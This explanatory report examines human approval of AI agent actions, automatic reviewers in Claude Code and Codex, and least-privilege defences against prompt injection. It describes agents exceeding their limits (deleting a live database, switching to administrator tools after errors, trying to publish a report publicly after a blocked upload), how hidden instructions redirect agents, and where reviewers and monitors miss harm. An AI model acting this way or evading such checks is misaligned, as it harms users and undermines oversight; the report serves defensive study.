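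## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

Approval at the checkout protects users only if they notice a bad order and refuse it. A large test of whether people do this comes from coding. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic reviewer would make most of those decisions, and published a study of how well people had made them.

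### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

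Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%. The automatic reviewer, tested on the same commands, blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
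|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone.

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The drop in the share of dangerous commands caught, from 17% to 5%, fits that description. But the testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so fatigue during the session can't be the main cause. They may have already had a habit of approving requests, or not understood the commands.

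The testers may also not have cared, since they were not guarding their own systems. A person with a live customer database on the machine would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also sells the reviewer offered as the alternative, and the commands may have been the kind that reviewer was built to block. The rate for people protecting their own work could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the reviewer's.

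Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, in which users were working on their own projects. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. However, users chose their own settings, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

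Companies could repeat the experiment on their own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer still catches them. Doing this with permission prompts would show a company how its engineers behave on systems they care about.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's view that many users click without reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. A 97% approval rate could come from a user who rejected 3% of prompts at random and so caught only 3% of the dangerous commands, or from a user who caught every dangerous command and also rejected some harmless ones for other reasons.

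The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many harmful commands they miss.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad, since a Python script can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

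Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines two very different choices, because stopping the prompts for one harmless command gives up much less oversight than stopping them all.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their own carelessness. One interviewee said that frequent prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every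 10 seconds I have to click something".

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. That conclusion applies to Visa's idea that an agent might offer to stop asking after a thousand approved purchases. If the user would have caught only 13.6% of unwanted orders, up to about 2.2% of orders could be unwanted even though the user approved all thousand, compared with 0.3% for a careful user. On $50 grocery orders without refunds, the expected loss could be as high as $1.10 an order instead of 15 cents.

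### How more prompts can mean less protection

Each approval prompt uses up attention that the user may need for a later one. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session, and a dangerous command is equally likely at any point. If the user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the user will catch about 8% overall.

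Now suppose that software lets 150 of those commands run without asking and sends the user only the 50 that look riskiest. The user catches 17% of the dangerous commands among those 50. This stops more dangerous commands than asking about all 200, as long as the 50 include more than 47% of the dangerous ones. Both approaches miss most dangerous commands, but the second spares the user 150 interruptions.

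*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the same effect with 125 sample actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, a simulated reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer sees every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. When the reviewer sees only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, including those the reviewer never sees.

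An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time against a policy that sent most of them for approval. A policy that sent about a quarter of them kept the reviewer alert, and the attack failed. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue and a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers were far less attentive.

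Users can also turn off the prompts entirely, and then no one checks an action before it runs unless another limit applies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. Reports of damage can't show how often automatic approval goes well, but they do show that some users turn to it when a session brings hundreds of prompts.

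### Supervising without approving each action

Someone who stops approving each action may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

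Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues found some support for this, since 69.2% of their respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the work when necessary.

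Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%), and getting approval for an action (11%). Such stops can prevent mistakes the agent suspects it might make, but they would not have helped at PocketOS if the agent was confident in its guess that the deletion affected only test data.

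The interruptions are limited evidence that users catch harmful actions. Even experienced users interrupted only 9% of turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarized the finding as users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a harmful action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists.

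The comparison may also reflect differences between heavy and casual users that existed from the start. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was using Claude Code several times a day. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

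Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its tester study supports this for long runs of routine commands. But a user who watches the agent and plans to interrupt it will usually be too late to stop actions that are both fast and hard to reverse. The agent at PocketOS erased the live database in about nine seconds, and a shopping agent can place an order with one click.

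### Studies from outside Anthropic

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people did much better at deciding whether to approve everyday actions. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, and still let through 94.1% of the actions needed for the day's tasks.

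Two of the seven were purchases. Twelve of the 34 people approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. No real money was at stake, and some people may have thought the insurance was a good idea. Even so, an agent that added small extras would have had about a third of them approved.

Yan's participants may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts concerned something the user had not asked for. An unrequested purchase is also easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command. A shopper approving a few orders a week is closer to Yan's participants than to a programmer answering the hundredth prompt of the day.

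In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight more, on sites designed to manipulate them. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

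A longer-term study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable, but the study had no direct measure of code quality.

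In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by planting the defects themselves. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

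A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect, though these samples are small. The study is also relevant to Anthropic's reading of its experienced users, because programmers with more experience of agents were no better at catching defects. Programmers who were advanced in the programming language did catch more, at 57.1% compared with 16.7% for beginners.

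### Fewer, larger or better-worded prompts

Fewer approval prompts save time, but they don't necessarily make people more careful. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that the user had not requested. These users blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by users who saw every prompt. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer's full day.

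A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among the people who had to approve every action. Yan couldn't determine why. A shopper who doesn't want insurance can decide that in advance with a "never" rule instead of relying on themselves to refuse it when asked.

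Larger approvals might work better because they give the user something worth reading, as the high rejection rate for plans suggests. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end of a task, when the agent could have wasted time on an early mistake. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers therefore built a model that places checks partway through a task, based on how likely each step is to fail and how long it takes to check or redo. The model minimises the user's time, so it would need to account separately for steps that could do lasting damage.

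When one approval covers many steps, people can also miss the step that matters. In the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions, and summaries could leave the errors out. A redesigned display made people more confident in their judgments, especially when those judgments were wrong.

The clearest gains come from giving users more of the facts they need to judge an action. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. A better prompt would show that the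 attachment contains data from the raw invoices.

They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
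| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from the log to the prompt about consequences, could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each version. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous command in a thousand.

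The better prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short description, and people using it refused a few more harmless requests. Half a minute is reasonable for checking a $200 purchase. But for a coding agent that asks 200 times in a session, the checks would take about 1.8 hours, so detailed prompts are practical only if something else decides which actions are worth asking about. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared to be irreversible.

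## Can an automatic reviewer take over the approving?

If a coding agent makes 200 requests in a session, something other than its user has to decide most of them. In Claude Code, a second AI model now does this in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Claude's browser extension now lets users choose between manual approval, automatic approval and no checks.

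### Which actions the reviewer judges

Auto mode lets many actions run without review. The agent can usually read files and search the project freely, because neither changes anything. It can also edit most files in the project folder, because the user can later inspect and reverse those edits with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of each file). A user's own narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply, but auto mode suspends broad permissions, including the interpreter rules that many users had written.

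Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project. The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the reviewer reasons through the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first check, so few wait for the slower one.

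The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside the company, and interfering with shared jobs that the agent didn't start. A user's request can override many of these rules, but only if it covers the specific danger. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't lift the block until the user also names the branch. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked even if the user asks for them, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally.

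Users can also add restrictions as they work. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to upload the code. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation. Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so the instruction can disappear. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that must never happen. Ordinary software enforces that rule, just as it enforces a card's spending limit.

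### What the reviewer doesn't read

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the reviewer might accept the claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page, since attackers can hide instructions in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

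Anthropic tested other combinations. When it included the explanations and tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. When it showed the reviewer only the actions, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things users had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the reviewer can't check some details of the agent's actions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Under the same restriction, a reviewer of shopping orders would see a product code but not the page showing what the code stood for.

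### The error rates

On 25 March 2026, Anthropic published results for the first check alone and for both checks together. The harmless actions came from its employees' real work. The overeager actions were also real, but the attempts to send data to outsiders were synthetic.

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
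| Data leaks let through (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false positives, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first check had caught. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The first check alone would stop about 9 of the harmful actions and block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second check would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40, but only about 8 of the harmful ones would be stopped.

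The second check therefore prevents roughly 780 mistaken blocks for each extra harmful action it lets through. If the delay from a mistaken block costs 10 cents, using only the first check is worthwhile when that extra harmful action would do more than $78 of damage. A developer working on a live customer database might reasonably accept the additional blocks. For someone editing a personal website with good backups, using both checks is probably better.

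Even with both checks, about five blocks in six would be mistakes in this example, because harmless actions so greatly outnumber harmful ones.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the reviewer is also more likely to miss those, the true rate is higher.

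In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request doesn't mention. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

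### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. With the first check alone, it would reach that limit after about 235.

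A mistaken block is tolerable when the agent has another way to do the task. A coding agent can often replace a blocked command with a safer one. But if the reviewer stops a shopping agent from buying concert tickets from the only shop that sells them, the agent has nothing else to try, and the user may miss out on the tickets.

Retries also give a harmful action more than one chance to pass. If an agent tried the same harmful step in three different forms, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed. The limit of three consecutive blocks prevents further retries from raising that chance without the user's involvement.

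Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual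 approval, it would have asked 720 times.

To measure false positives, OpenAI checked how often the reviewer approved actions that users had already approved, and found that it did so 99.1% of the time. This shows that the reviewer would rarely frustrate those users. It is weaker evidence that the actions were safe, because people also approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Claude Code's reviewer caught 83% in March, but the two companies used different test cases, so the figures don't show which product is better.

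Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, since OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. They also say it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

### Evidence from real use

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August, it compared auto mode with the average user instead and argued that auto mode was at least as safe. The study of 1,053 testers supports that claim for dangerous commands in a test environment. For people's own projects, Anthropic's evidence is the comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%).

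A model graded these sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Comparing only flagged sessions could produce such a gap even if auto mode prevented no harm. Suppose each setting leads to six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety system flags all six. If it flags 100 manual sessions in total, 6% of them are seriously harmful. If it flags 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because it also flags blocked attempts, the share is 2.4%. A fair comparison needs the share of all sessions that were seriously harmful, which Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic also drew only on users who had agreed to let it use their data,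 and they may work differently from other users.

The grading could favour auto mode too. The reviewer's typical mistake is to read too much permission into a user's words. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would classify the resulting harm as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%.

Anthropic also reports a gain in usefulness. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the setting submitted about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could well explain the increase, but the people who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of Claude Code, or may have been doing work that suits long unattended sessions. The figure also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests.

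### Ambiguous requests

Independent researchers got much worse results when they made requests vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. Each task had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to change and similar items it had to leave alone. Some requests named the exact item, while others were as vague as saying that some stale jobs "could use attention".

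The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected forbidden items. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a false negative rate of 81%.

Some of the harmful actions never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items, which had the same effect. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, so all 51 harmful edits went through. The lack of review matters less for ordinary code, which a programmer can restore, than for a file that controls a running system.

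The reviewer also got many of the actions it did judge wrong, letting through 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no review.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. Their tasks were meant to be hard, and they tested the version of auto mode available in April. But people do make vague requests, and "cancel my old subscriptions" is no clearer than many requests in the test.

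*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 forbidden actions its agent attempted, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The paper found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones.

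They also found a reason, which is that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of numbered work tickets. The request didn't mention ownership, but the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files.

It seems reasonable to expect a reviewer to apply some rules that nobody stated. A careful colleague would hesitate before deleting another person's files, even without being told to. Anthropic sets the same standard by instructing the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

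Yang and colleagues then added to each request one statement of which items the agent could change, for example only the user's own. The three reviewers judged the same actions again, with and without the statement.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, with statement | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, with statement |
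|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The clearer request reduced both kinds of error, whereas Anthropic's second check had reduced one and increased the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements, none of them attempted a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended as intended rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

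Switching to a more capable model from the same company did not make the reviewers more reliable. The reviewers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more of the actions they should have blocked. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every request to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Mistaken blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

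Better information helped once the rules were clear. When nine models took the same test, reviewers that couldn't see tool results missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations even with the added statement, because the command contained only a job number. With the results included, they missed 4%. Yang and colleagues did not test whether attackers could exploit a reviewer that reads tool results.

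The samples are small, and Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent. In three tests on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The researchers also wrote the statements from the answer key, so the statements left nothing out. A real user would sometimes forget a restriction or not know that one was needed.

When the limits of a request are unclear, Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent ask the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This interrupts the user less, but the reviewer has to guess what the user would have answered.

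### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to test the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the successful attacks and then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across seen and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

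On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had only fixed the particular cases it was shown. Anthropic did not publish a new false positive rate with these results, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

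A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%.

It is hard to judge auto mode's reviewer from these results, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with auto mode off and no other safeguards. Codex's reviewer made a much larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the same OpenAI model with full access and no reviewer. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

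Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't mean the risk is zero, especially since the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios. On 26 August, Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had extracted Operator's instructions, reported attacks that got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger himself warned against treating such small samples as a general success rate. But the attacks do show that a determined attacker could find cases the commissioned test had missed.

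The programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic published its results. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also doubted that any version of it could stop harmful code inside a software package that the agent appeared to have a good reason to install. He responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage.

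## How much work is lost when an agent's tools and data are restricted?

Willison's preference for running agents without access to dangerous data or tools follows an old rule of computer security called least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs. In principle, the rule prevents no useful work, because it removes only access the task doesn't need. In practice, someone has to work out what the task needs, often before the work starts, and the available access doesn't always match those needs, as with the grocery login that Fowler gave Operator.

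### Three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 97 simulated tasks that researchers still use to measure how much work is lost under such restrictions. The agent works with made-up email, calendars, chat messages, travel bookings and bank accounts. It might have to pay a bill described in a file, or invite a colleague whose email address is on her website. The 629 security tests pair these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, and hide instructions in material the agent would read.

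They measured the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack, which shows how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness in normal operation. They also measured the share it completed under attack, which falls if a defence stops the attacker only by stopping the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

An agent that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% and would be useless. Some real results come close to this. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), only 4% of attacks succeeded against the small model Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, compared with 33% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But Llama also completed only 34% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88% for Gemini. Many of Llama's runs failed because of faulty tool calls before an attack could take effect.

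The same paper tested a detector that stops the agent whenever something it reads looks like a hidden instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the detector cut the attack success rate from 33% to 6%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 88% to 47%.

### Offering only the tools a task needs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple form of least privilege called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools the task requires, and software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise the user's email gets a tool for reading messages but none for sending them. With GPT-4o, the filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something.

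The filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, which was true of 17% of the attack cases. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, so an attacker can try to misuse that tool through hidden instructions.

The filter also rules out tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a parcel hasn't arrived and fix the problem. The agent chooses tools for reading email and tracking deliveries, then finds a message from the seller asking for a claim form. It has no tool for submitting forms, so the user has to finish the job.

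How much work is lost to the tool filter depends heavily on the model that picks the tools. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, adding the filter cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 72% to 67% with GPT-4o-mini, but from 88% to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Gemini may have picked too few tools.

### Letting the agent choose among its tools

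A developer could leave all the tools available and rely on the agent to choose the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how well eleven models do this on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three had broader powers than the task needed. The narrower tools returned a temporary error the first time the agent tried them.

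In one task, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. It tried an ordinary enrolment tool and got a message to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that skipped the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks before trying all the narrower ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but switched to one in another 48 after trying one or two of the narrower ones.

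These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the narrower tools always failed at first and the powerful ones never did. They still suggest that an agent that chooses tools carefully when everything works may stop doing so after an error.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from using unnecessarily powerful tools. It raised the refusal rate of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 22% to 86% on a test of harmful tasks, but the model's use of such tools also rose, from 50% to 61%. So Yang and colleagues trained three small models to prefer narrower tools. They first showed the models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them most for finishing a task with narrower tools alone. Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

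After training, the models kept between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. These tests don't measure how many of the simulated tasks an agent finishes, so the training's effect on task completion is unknown. The training may make agents slower, because it rewards them for trying every narrower tool before using a broader one.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

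CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the order of the agent's actions as well as its tools. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, such as an amount or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan and controls where each value can go. Hidden instructions in an email can't add a step, because the plan is already complete when the agent opens the email.

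Legitimate instructions can't add a step to the plan either. Suppose a user tells the agent to read the landlord's email and follow the instructions in it. If the plan allows for a change in rent, the agent can read the new amount and update the payment. But if the landlord also asks for a meter reading, the agent can't send one because the plan has no step for it.

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still be manipulated in some ways. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation. Text in one hotel's listing could sway the agent's choice, because choosing a hotel is part of the plan.

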